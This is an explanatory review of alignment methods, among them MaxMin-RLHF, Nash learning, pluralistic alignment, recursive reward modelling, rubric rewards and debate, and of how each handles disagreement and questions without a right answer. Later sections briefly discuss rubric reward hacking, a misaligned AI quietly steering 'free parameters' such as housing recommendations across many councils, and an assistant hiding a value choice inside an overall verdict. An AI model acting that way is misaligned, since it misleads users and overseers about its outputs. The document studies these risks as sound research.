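Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt, unless P equals NP. But a small set can be approximately calibrated. If one could pick k annotators at random and copy their preferences exactly, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 copies would keep the typical error to about 10 percentage points. In practice, nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences, so the researchers build the set one model at a time, training each new model on the error left by the earlier ones and then readjusting the weights.

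They tried this on four datasets, one of which used scores from models in place of human ratings. Sets of two to four reward models had a lower error than any single reward model that always votes with the majority. This test is easier than it sounds, because a model that votes for Bali is 40 points off on a 60 to 40 split, whereas ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, read as probabilities, can predict 60% exactly. The more important difference is that developers end up with several language models, so they can show a user all the replies, choose a model that suits the user, or draw one at random by weight. With a weighted draw, 60% of travellers hear about Bali.

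### Raising the score of the worst-served group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) aim to make the least satisfied group of annotators as satisfied as possible. They choose the number of groups in advance and start with one reward model for each. They assign each annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable, retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeat until the groups stop changing. Then, at each step of training the language model, they calculate how well its answers score with each group's reward model and update the language model to raise the lowest score.

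In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced positive, short ones. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted only 42% of the minority's choices correctly, which is worse than chance. For one pair of groups, the language model trained on such lopsided data beat its starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. The new method achieved 57.5% and 60%, but the test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

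A review can be both positive and short, but when two groups prefer different holiday destinations, recommending just one will disappoint one of the groups. If each group gives its preferred destination a score of 1 and the other a score of 0, the policy that is best for the worst-served group recommends each place half the time, whether the groups split 60 to 40 or 99 to 1. In the three-voter cycle, with 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, the best policy by the same standard gives each answer a third of the time.

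These results depend on comparing one group's scores with another's, and annotators' choices do not settle how to do that. Adding ten to every score in one group would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but that group would probably never count as the worst served. In the college admissions example, the outcome depends on the starting points someone chooses for each group. If both groups of students start from zero, mentioning Pell Grants lowers the worst score from 0 to −1, so the rule leaves the grants out, as ordinary RLHF does. If low-income students start far behind, the rule includes the grants.

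### A model that no rival beats

Nash learning does without individual scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer one to the other. They then look for a language model, π, that does as well as possible against its toughest rival, π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

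Game theorists call the solution a Nash equilibrium. Any model ties with a copy of itself, so the best achievable value is 50%, which means no rival wins more often than it loses.

In the three-voter cycle, a model that always answers A loses to one that always answers C, but a model that gives each answer a third of the time ties with every rival. The proportions also change gradually as the population changes. Munos and colleagues describe a similar cycle among three types of people. If one type's share falls by two percentage points, the equilibrium moves from 33% for each answer to about 34%, 34% and 31%. Ordinary RLHF with no penalty would switch entirely to one answer.

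The method gives a minority much less weight when there is no cycle. A model that always recommends Bali beats any model that sometimes recommends Alaska, so a 60 to 40 split in Bali's favor produces Bali every time. The researchers also use a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes this result less extreme. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model that recommends the two equally often, Bali's share would be 73%.

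Their algorithm searches for the equilibrium by repeatedly training the model to beat a blend of its current and starting versions. On a summarisation task, the best variant beat an RLHF model in 60% of comparisons, as judged by Google's PaLM 2. The researchers warn that the comparison is not fair because the two methods rely on different learned models. A single AI's judgments are also weak evidence of how well the summaries served people with different needs.

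The table compares the methods. The RLHF row assumes β = 0.1 and an even start, and the others leave out the penalty.

| Method | 60 to 40 split | Three-voter cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Bali 98% of the time | Equal scores, so accidents of training decide |
| Distributional preference learning | Depends on the ranges and on how cautious the developer is | Equal averages with bell curves, a weakened cycle otherwise |
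| Pairwise calibration, drawing a model at random | Bali 60% of the time | Each answer a third of the time |
| MaxMin-RLHF, with equal scales | Bali 50% of the time | Each answer a third of the time |
| Nash learning | Bali every time | Each answer a third of the time |

### What voting theory can and cannot settle

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into a decision, and it can be used to compare rules for doing so. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use the theory to decide which people give feedback, what kind of feedback they give, and how to combine and use it. Developers make these decisions anyway, and the theory can show in advance what a rule will do.

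One danger is that adding a near-copy of an answer can change which answer scores highest. In the earlier five-person example, including C moves the top score from A to B. Everyone ranks C directly after B, so C could be just a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that language models constantly produce such paraphrases. Nash learning avoids the problem in this example because A beats both B and C.

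The same example shows how annotators could manipulate the result, a risk that Siththaranjan and colleagues also raise. If A's three supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 7 points to 4 and C's rises to 5, so A wins with 6.

Arrow's theorem rules out only a method that meets all of Arrow's conditions, so it does not show that all these rules are equally bad or that training on diverse feedback is hopeless. Each repair gives something up or uses information beyond rankings. Nash learning produces proportions instead of a ranking. MaxMin-RLHF compares the sizes of different groups' scores, which rankings do not contain. Pairwise calibration keeps the rankings separate, and drawing one at random resembles letting a randomly chosen annotator decide. The theorem also has no bearing on whether a question has a right answer, since experts' rankings of three explanations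 of the same event could form a cycle too.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a narrower impossibility result. A language model trained on one reward model must serve a group with distinctive preferences less well than it could have, and the guaranteed shortfall grows as the group becomes smaller or more unusual. Using several reward models removes this obstacle, but a single language model still cannot give every group its favourite answer.

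### Three targets for the meat question

Voting rules help choose between answers, but a chatbot doesn't always have to choose. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three targets for a model that serves people with different values. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever viewpoint the user or developer specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

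Suppose 80% of a country's adults think eating meat is not wrong and 20% think it is. The three targets then recommend different replies.

| Target | Reply to "Is it wrong to eat meat?" |
|---|---|
| Range of reasonable answers | Sets out the case that it is wrong, the case that it is acceptable if the animals live well, and the case that it is acceptable in general |
| Steerable to a viewpoint | "Yes, in most cases" for someone who asks from a view that gives animal suffering equal weight, and a different reply from other views |
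| Matching a population | "No" to about eight users in ten and "yes" to the other two |

Steering a model towards a specific ethical theory can make a contested question determinate, because the theory may allow only one faithful answer. A relativist would say that the question was incomplete until a theory was specified, while a realist would say that specifying one changes the question from what is wrong to what the theory implies. Steering towards a population is less likely to produce a single answer, since its members also disagree.

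Matching a population's distribution of answers makes sense for a researcher simulating a survey, but it is odd for a user who asks once and gets a flat "yes" by chance. It can also hide large errors. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other choosing option A. A model that reverses the two groups' views still matches the overall 50-50 split.

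Ordinary training seems to move models away from this target. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between models' answers to survey questions and those of people in the United States, where 0 means identical distributions. After alignment training, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. These are small, old models, and a multiple-choice survey is very different from a conversation. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model directly to give the range of reasonable answers.

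### Evidence on keeping disagreement

PRISM is a collection of chatbot ratings from 1,500 participants from 75 countries. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that preferences about AI behaviour vary with the person and the context. Some participants also gave very different scores to near-identical answers, which shows that some of the variation lies within individuals. A method that treats each rating as a stable viewpoint would preserve this inconsistency along with the disagreement between people.

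Demographic groups explain only part of the variation in ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but agreement within each gender was only 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Steering a model to "the female view" would therefore mean choosing one of the many views women hold.

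The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the outputs and measured how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Treatment of ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average them | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 0.146 |
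| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but the size of the training sets may explain part of the pattern, since keeping every rating leaves far more examples than keeping only unanimous cases. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative because both give one label per answer. Averaging did much better than majority voting and nearly as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that the useful information was how toxic people found an answer overall, which a single number can represent. The experiment does not measure whether the trained models reflected more people's views. It also treats less toxicity as better, so it cannot show what to do when people disagree about which direction is an improvement.

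Chua and colleagues studied what they call "preference-validity compression," in which developers reduce several acceptable answers to one training target. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers, judged by three participants who could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, most raters accepted at least two answers, so keeping only the most popular one would discard at least one of these.

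That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-supported answers. The study shows that people often accept several answers when allowed to, which a forced choice between two would have hidden. It does not show that particular groups support particular answers.

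### Which views belong in the reply

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". One objection is that the second condition could admit a popular answer that nobody can defend. They acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that current models do this badly. They also allow developers to impose further restrictions, and they don't recommend any one target for every question. This answers the objection well for the holiday question, where a preference needs no further justification. It is a weaker answer for the meat question if moral realism is true, because a survey of people's beliefs could then leave out the correct answer.

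Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that some views should not be represented at all. They want developers to train models for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow pluralism only within those limits. One of their examples is that people in rich countries typically underestimate the share of the world's children who are vaccinated, so a model that matched these people's views would repeat the mistake. Where bribery is normal, a model that followed local preferences might help people pay bribes.

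Pluralists already accept some limits. Sorensen and colleagues would let developers refuse to steer a model towards hate speech, and Halpern and colleagues prove that one can remove the reward models furthest from the population's preferences without losing much calibration. The remaining dispute is partly about priority, since Kazeev and Phan think limits should come first and representation second. Their limits work best on determinate questions such as vaccination rates. On the meat question, both "yes" and "no" can be honest, lawful and consistent with the facts, so the limits don't settle the answer. Removing outliers has a different weakness, because if a moral question has a right answer that only a few people have found, their reward models would be among the first removed for being far from other people's views.

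A model may learn several acceptable answers to a question but still give only one. Training can cause this unintentionally, because a reply that sets out several views is scored like any other. Sorensen and colleagues note that RLHF will reinforce such replies only as far as users prefer them, and that people tend to prefer assertive answers.

Whether this matters depends on the question. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which some people date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The question is underspecified, and a reply can give both dates and explain the difference. But a traveller may want just one suggestion. Neither Alaska nor Bali would be a mistake, so that person loses little by getting only one, and drawing from a calibrated set would still give other travellers different suggestions.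 Halpern and colleagues do not recommend drawing an opinion at random on highly contested issues. They think a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer, but they warn that a reply that seems neutral can still frame the issue in a biased way.

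## Recursive reward modelling: when help with evaluation leaves nothing to check

Human feedback requires people to judge a model's outputs, but some outputs are too long or too technical for anyone to judge alone. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training AI assistants to help people judge them. An assistant can find mistakes that a person would miss, but when a question has no determinate answer, there may be no mistake to find.

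The basic method, reward modelling, works like RLHF, with a single user giving the feedback. In the recursive version, the user trains an agent, A₁, on a fairly simple task. A₁ then helps the user evaluate the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which in turn helps evaluate A₃, and so on. Each assistant's task has to be simpler than the task it helps evaluate. One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose.

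### Two assumptions

Leike and colleagues assume that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, pointing out that machine learning can already handle fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They also assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an extremely long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

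"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" covers only one agent and one user. It leaves out the "preference payload", meaning whose preferences the agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences. It claims that the method is compatible with any ethical view if the user can supply enough feedback. This sets aside disagreement between people, but a single user can also face a vague question or a choice between incomparable options.

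The assumption about intentions holds for the diamond question, because the user wants a true report. It also holds for the summary question once the user has said who will read the summary. But a traveller choosing between Alaska and Bali may have no preference for the reward model to learn. Giving both trips equal scores would misrepresent this, because a small discount on one would then settle the choice. For the chair question, labelled examples can teach a model the clear cases, but in borderline cases they only record what this user happened to call a chair. A reward model can learn a user's firm view about eating meat, but it will then predict that view whether or not the view is correct.

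Leike and colleagues acknowledge an exception to their assumption that evaluation is easier than production. The assumption may not hold for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Anyone can answer "yes" to the questions about the diamond, the chair or eating meat. The researchers argue that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, since checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

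### Good explanations for opposite answers

This works well for the diamond. Suppose an agent says the diamond is gone and cites a drop in the weight on its stand at 2 a.m. An assistant can check the sensor's records and look for other causes of the drop. If the diamond is still there, any explanation of its absence must contain a false claim or a bad inference, so careful checking may expose the error.

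Suppose one agent explains that eating meat is wrong because farm animals suffer and it is wrong to cause serious suffering for an unnecessary pleasure. Another agrees that farm animals suffer but argues that human interests matter so much more that raising animals for food is acceptable. Assistants can check what animals feel and whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and both explanations may pass. The agents would still disagree about how much animals' interests matter, which is what made the question contested.

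A moral realist would reply that at least one of the moral premises is false, so there is still an error to find. Further argument may help. For instance, an assistant could ask someone who gives animals' interests little weight why they object to cruelty to dogs. But one person might respond by giving up meat and another by caring less about dogs, and the evaluation procedure does not determine which of them has corrected a mistake.

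Explanations are still worth asking for because they expose factual errors and show the user which premise an answer depends on. A user who firmly accepts one of the premises can then get a determinate answer to a different question, "What follows from my values?" That is close to the aim of Leike and colleagues, who wanted to align an agent with one user's intentions.

### Rewarding one set of behaviours

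Leike and colleagues hope that reward modelling can prevent a class of failures, such as agents resisting being switched off or causing harmful side effects. They give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. A history is a record of everything an agent has observed and done. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves in an aligned way and avoids all these failures. If H is not empty, there is a reward function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history is in H. An agent that earns the maximum reward will stay within H. The researchers note that a reward model might still be unable to learn this function from a realistic amount of data.

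The proof assumes that H is a set with a precise boundary, but alignment is a vague concept. Suppose a robot has to repair an antique chair without turning it into a different chair. Replacing one leg is clearly acceptable and swapping the whole chair for a new one clearly isn't, but replacing half the parts is a borderline case. The proof still holds if the designers use a smaller set that contains only clear cases, such as repairs that replace at most one part. The robot will then refuse some repairs that the owner would have liked. Many other sets would also satisfy the proof, which gives no reason to prefer any of them.

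Disputed edges cause more trouble. One member of a household might think a robot cook should never prepare meat, while another thinks it should never refuse a request for steak. Each has a non-empty set of acceptable histories, so the proof works for each separately. But once someone has asked for a steak, no behaviour is acceptable to both, so the set they share is empty and the proof does not apply. The paper excludes conflicts between users, so this isn't a flaw in the proof, but someone has to settle the dispute before H can be defined.

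### Evaluating a housing paper

A more realistic task shows the limits of the assistants' help. A councillor asks an AI agent whether her city should allow six-storey buildings in districts where the limit is now two storeys. The agent writes a 200-page paper recommending the change. She cannot check it all herself, so she divides the evaluation among assistants.

| Part of the evaluation | Kind of question | What an assistant can do |
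|---|---|---|
| Do the cited studies support the claims? | Determinate | Read the studies |
| How much will rents fall in ten years? | Hard but determinate | Test the forecasting method on other cities' past rents |
| Will the new flats be affordable? | Underspecified and vague | Apply a standard that the councillor chooses, such as 30% of a nurse's salary |
| Has the paper left out an important goal? | Partly contested | Suggest goals that other people care about |
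| Do lower rents justify the disruption to current residents? | Contested, and perhaps incomparable | Show what follows from different priorities |

The first two rows suit recursive reward modelling very well. The last row is different because the answer depends on how the goals are weighted. Suppose the assistants rate two policies out of ten for affordability and for stability in current residents' lives. Allowing taller buildings gets 8 and 4, while keeping the height limit and subsidising rents gets 5 and 8. If both goals have equal weight, the subsidy wins by 6.5 to 6. If affordability has 60% of the weight, taller buildings win by 6.4 to 6.2. The result changes when the weight on affordability passes 4/7, or about 57%.

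A moral realist may think one weighting is correct, but checking citations and forecasts won't show which one. A good assistant would tell the councillor that the recommendation depends on whether affordability deserves more than 57% of the weight, and leave that decision to her. She may find that she has no exact weight in mind, and if she gave a number anyway, it would enter the calculation as if it were a firm judgment.

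An assistant could also combine the ratings itself and report only that the paper's recommendation is sound. It would then have chosen a weight without telling anyone, and the councillor might mistake its choice for a finding. This becomes more likely as the chain of agents grows if, as Leike and colleagues expect, users leave more of the details to assistants they trust. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a related concern that even correct results in AI-written safety research could lead to an overconfident overall assessment.

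Dividing up the evaluation involves value judgments too. Leike and colleagues say that the division must be exhaustive, since an agent might push any neglected aspect in an undesirable direction. They suggest having one agent propose a division and another point out what is missing. The second agent would catch an omission such as flood risk. But if it says the paper ignores the character of the neighbourhood, someone still has to decide whether the evaluation should cover that. They also suggest learning from real-world results. In ten years, the council will know what happened to rents, but its members may still disagree about whether the change was worthwhile.

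### From critiques to rubrics

Early work on AI assistance used written critiques. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Critiques help most when readers can recognise a flaw once someone has pointed it out. A critic could argue persuasively that the housing paper gives too little weight to current residents, but another could argue the opposite just as persuasively about a paper that favours the subsidy.

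More recent work often uses rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer. Developers had already trained models successfully on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rubrics as a way to extend this training to tasks with no such check. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. A judge model then decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

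reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating out of ten. This version did best overall, but in it the judge weights the criteria, like the assistant that reports only an overall verdict on the housing paper.

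In one experiment, they tested small models on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores answers with rubrics written by physicians.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

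Training with rubrics clearly helped, although the test also used rubrics and so favoured models trained on them. It also improved results on difficult multiple-choice science questions, which have an answer key. But the best rubrics were based on reference answers. On a contested question, a rubric based on a reference answer that takes one side would probably reward that side.

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother may be overridden. An essential criterion required the answer to state that it should not be. One response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated that response 4.99 out of 5, and a DeepSeek model rated it 1.96.

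When two judges' ratings of a response are too far apart, Liu and colleagues' method discards the case by giving the response the average reward for that prompt, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Combined with giving confident judges more weight, this filter raised the HealthBench score to 36.4%, from 33.9% with the best single judge. But the filter does not identify contested questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the discarded cases, which suggests that it was simply more lenient. If a response had agreed with the rubric about the child's refusal, both judges would probably have rated it highly, and training would have reinforced the rubric's side.

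Adding up criteria can also favour the wrong answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the loss on easier ones. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, four optional criteria are worth more than an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which equal weights produce a similar result. Of two answers to a question about longer opening or working hours, one explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, but the other, less informative one scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Training on a rubric like this would teach a model to give a firm recommendation where a balanced answer is better.

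Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found the problem that Leike and colleagues had feared from an incomplete evaluation. They trained a model on medical rubrics and had three leading AI models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 2.91 points less concise and 0.85 points less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, which may explain the change. Judgments made without rubrics aren't ground truth either, but a loss of factual accuracy is a defect whatever values one holds.

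### How far people agree on rubrics

Experts readily approve one another's rubrics. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals in law and finance, who wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. Independent experts who reviewed the finished rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. But approving a criterion is easier than thinking of the same one independently, and the project's rules already required criteria that most readers would agree on. Writers also included hints about the relevant country or state, partly to make the rubrics less subjective, which removes underspecification before grading begins.

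Experts agree less when they apply the criteria. Two experts grading answers for PRBench had an agreement score of 0.59, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of items, for a score of 0.51.

Rubrics for the same task can also differ in ways that are hard to see. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three independently generated rubrics for each coding task. They had almost the same average length, about 10.4 criteria, but the scores for a piece of code varied four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric. A developer who used only one rubric and found its scores stable would miss most of this variation. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that human graders' total scores for students'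 work stayed stable even though they disagreed on several individual criteria, so agreement on a total can hide disagreement about what makes an answer good.

Clearer wording removes some disagreements. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a criterion required a guide cane to have "sections that are a white color". One annotator thought this meant at least two white sections, but the designer would have accepted one. Other criteria are probably harder to fix. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement on 27.9% of judgments about critical analysis, such as how well an answer assesses strengths and limitations, compared with 14.3% of judgments about depth.

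*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides the best evidence on the causes of disagreement. Physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. For some prompts, other physicians had recorded whether the prompt lacked information or was medically uncertain.

| Type of prompt | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
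|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

This suggests that filling in missing details would reduce disagreement, though the type of prompt explained only about 3% of the variation. Questions without a right answer may still cause extra disagreement. Medical uncertainty often concerns a fact that nobody knows yet, and physicians can agree that a good answer should admit this, but they might not agree on how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

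### Choices the evaluator leaves open

Even a well-written rubric can give many different answers the same score, leaving the agent to choose among them. In *Unexploitable search*, a proposal from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Pfau and Irving (2025) call the features that the reward leaves open "free parameters". They worry that a misaligned AI could set these to serve its own aim while still earning a high score on every output.

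Suppose 200 councils each ask an agent for a housing paper, and the rubric gives equal scores to well-argued papers whichever policy they recommend. If the agent recommended taller buildings every time, no single paper would contain an error, but the agent would have influenced housing policy in 200 cities. A bias the agent picked up by accident in training could have the same effect.

Pfau and Irving propose a training game that rewards unpredictability. One model secretly picks a feature that an answer might have, and a second model writes an answer. If the answer has the feature, the first model wins by writing an equally good answer without it. The second model would be easy to beat if it always made the same choice, so its best strategy is to spread its answers evenly across all the high-scoring ones.

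The proposal is at an early stage. It assumes that every harmful answer has a harmless alternative with a similar score, and even then it guarantees only that at least half of the answers will be harmless. A commenter objected that this guarantee is far too weak and preferred to keep the AI's behaviour close to what a person would do. A defender of the game replied that scattered choices would at least make it hard to pursue one hidden aim across many requests. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists ways of testing such methods among its open research questions.

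Random choice suits the holiday question better than the housing papers. In the housing papers, it would stop the agent from pushing every city towards the same policy, but each council's recommendation would depend on chance. A rubric could instead require the paper to state the 57% threshold and let the council choose the weight.

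## Debate: what the game does when neither answer is right

In recursive reward modelling, assistants help a person check one agent's work, whereas in debate the person watches two agents argue, each rewarded for beating the other. This gives both agents a reason to expose mistakes, which should help whenever either answer contains one. But the person has to name a winner even when neither answer is wrong, or neither is right.

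Irving and colleagues proposed the debate game in 2018. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. Nobody assigns them sides, and they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, perhaps under the instruction to choose the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. After training, an agent can answer without holding a debate, because training has favoured answers that would hold up in one.

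The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test for each kind of question. If it holds, two strong agents should both end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The claim doesn't help much when the agents give different answers and neither is lying.

### A judge who always answers true or false

The main theoretical argument for debate models the human judge as a fast true-or-false function, H. Alone, H can settle only easy questions. If one agent can offer H a solution, H can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check. With two agents, Alice wins if she can make a statement to which Bob has no winning reply, and each further turn extends the range of questions H can settle. If longer questions can have longer debates, that range covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can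 solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, Alice claims a total for the number of primes with up to 200 binary digits, and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and after about 200 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, whereas the best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10³⁰ steps.

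This argument requires H to return 1 or 0 for every statement. This causes no problem for questions about primes, but it also guarantees a verdict on questions that have no answer. If a game must end in a win for one side, and both players see every move, one of them has a winning strategy. One side will therefore win under optimal play, whatever the question.

Suppose someone replaces the 100 parts of a chair one at a time, and H has to judge at each stage whether "this is still the same chair" is true. H answers "true" at the start and "false" at the end, so its answer must switch somewhere. The debaters can find a switch in seven steps, say at the 62nd part, by halving the range as they did for the primes. The switch shows only where this judge changes its answer, though it could be mistaken for a discovery about the chair. Even philosophers who believe that vague words have exact hidden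 boundaries have no reason to expect the boundary to be at the 62nd part.

Later formal work kept a similar assumption. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) give every answer a number for its distance from the truth, with 0 for a correct answer. For a debate about which restaurant to choose, the distance could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. They also mention debates about which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. A single distance, like a single reward score, cannot represent incomparable options. They mention a possible extension in which the judge may ignore an uninformative debate.

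### Alaska, Bali and a cycle

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply can change the judge's mind, and the debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change it.

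"AI safety via debate" adds that two rounds are enough to find the best destination if the judge can rank pairs of destinations. If Alice names anything but the best place, Bob can name a better one and win, so Alice has to open with the best. This argument also assumes that there is a destination no other beats, which a verdict on each pair doesn't guarantee.

A panel of judges may not have a consistent ranking of the answers. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges to protect against individual bias, but Condorcet's example of three voters shows that majority preferences can be cyclic. A panel of three might prefer Alaska to Bali, Bali to Hawaii, and Hawaii to Alaska, each by two votes to one.

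| Alice's opening answer | Bob's winning reply |
|---|---|
| Alaska | Hawaii |
| Bali | Alaska |
| Hawaii | Bali |

Bob always wins, whatever Alice says. Training therefore doesn't favor any opening over another, and which one she uses will probably depend on chance events in training.

The agents could instead answer at the same time, as they do in Kovařík and Carey's model. The game is then rock-paper-scissors. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the opponent names the three places with probabilities a, b and h, the expected payoffs are:

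- Alaska: b − h
- Bali: h − a
- Hawaii: a − b

These add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and the opponent's strategy can be exploited. All three are zero only when a, b and h are equal, so at equilibrium each agent names each destination a third of the time. That is a reasonable way to treat three options in a cycle, but a user who asks once gets one destination, with no indication that it is arbitrary.

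If the agents spoke in turn, a developer might notice the cycle because the second speaker would win far too often. Irving and colleagues point out that this advantage would be measurable, and one of their remedies is to have the agents speak simultaneously. Here, that remedy would also remove the evidence of the cycle. A developer could still ask the same question many times and see that the answers vary, but poorly trained agents' answers might also vary on a hard question that has a determinate answer.

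Incomparable options can be even harder to detect. If a judge cannot rank Alaska and Bali but picks Bali 60% of the time on a whim, both agents do best by always naming Bali. Asking the question repeatedly would produce perfect agreement, as if Bali were the right answer. Nash learning gives the same result for the same reason.

### Arguing that nobody can say

For questions that a debate cannot settle, Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and successfully argues that ignorance is justified. Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare with confidence. To defeat her, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali and show that Alaska has no offsetting advantage that the judge finds incomparable with it.

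If Bob says that Bali is warmer, Alice can point to Alaska's glaciers, and a judge who cannot weigh warmth against glaciers should accept her plea. If the Alaskan hotel has closed and there is nowhere else to stay, Bob wins, because the glaciers don't make up for having nowhere to stay. The rule therefore separates a real dilemma from a choice where one option has a decisive flaw, as a traveller would want.

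This treats incomparability as a form of ignorance, although Chang and Raz would say there may be nothing left to know. Irving and colleagues' more formal example does involve ignorance. One agent claims that a long board game cannot be resolved within 100 moves. The agents then play 100 moves, one trying to finish quickly and the other to delay, and the judge sees whether the game has ended. There is no equivalent check for the holiday. Alice could use the small-improvement argument to show that the judge does not regard the trips as equal, but the judge might still not know which is better.

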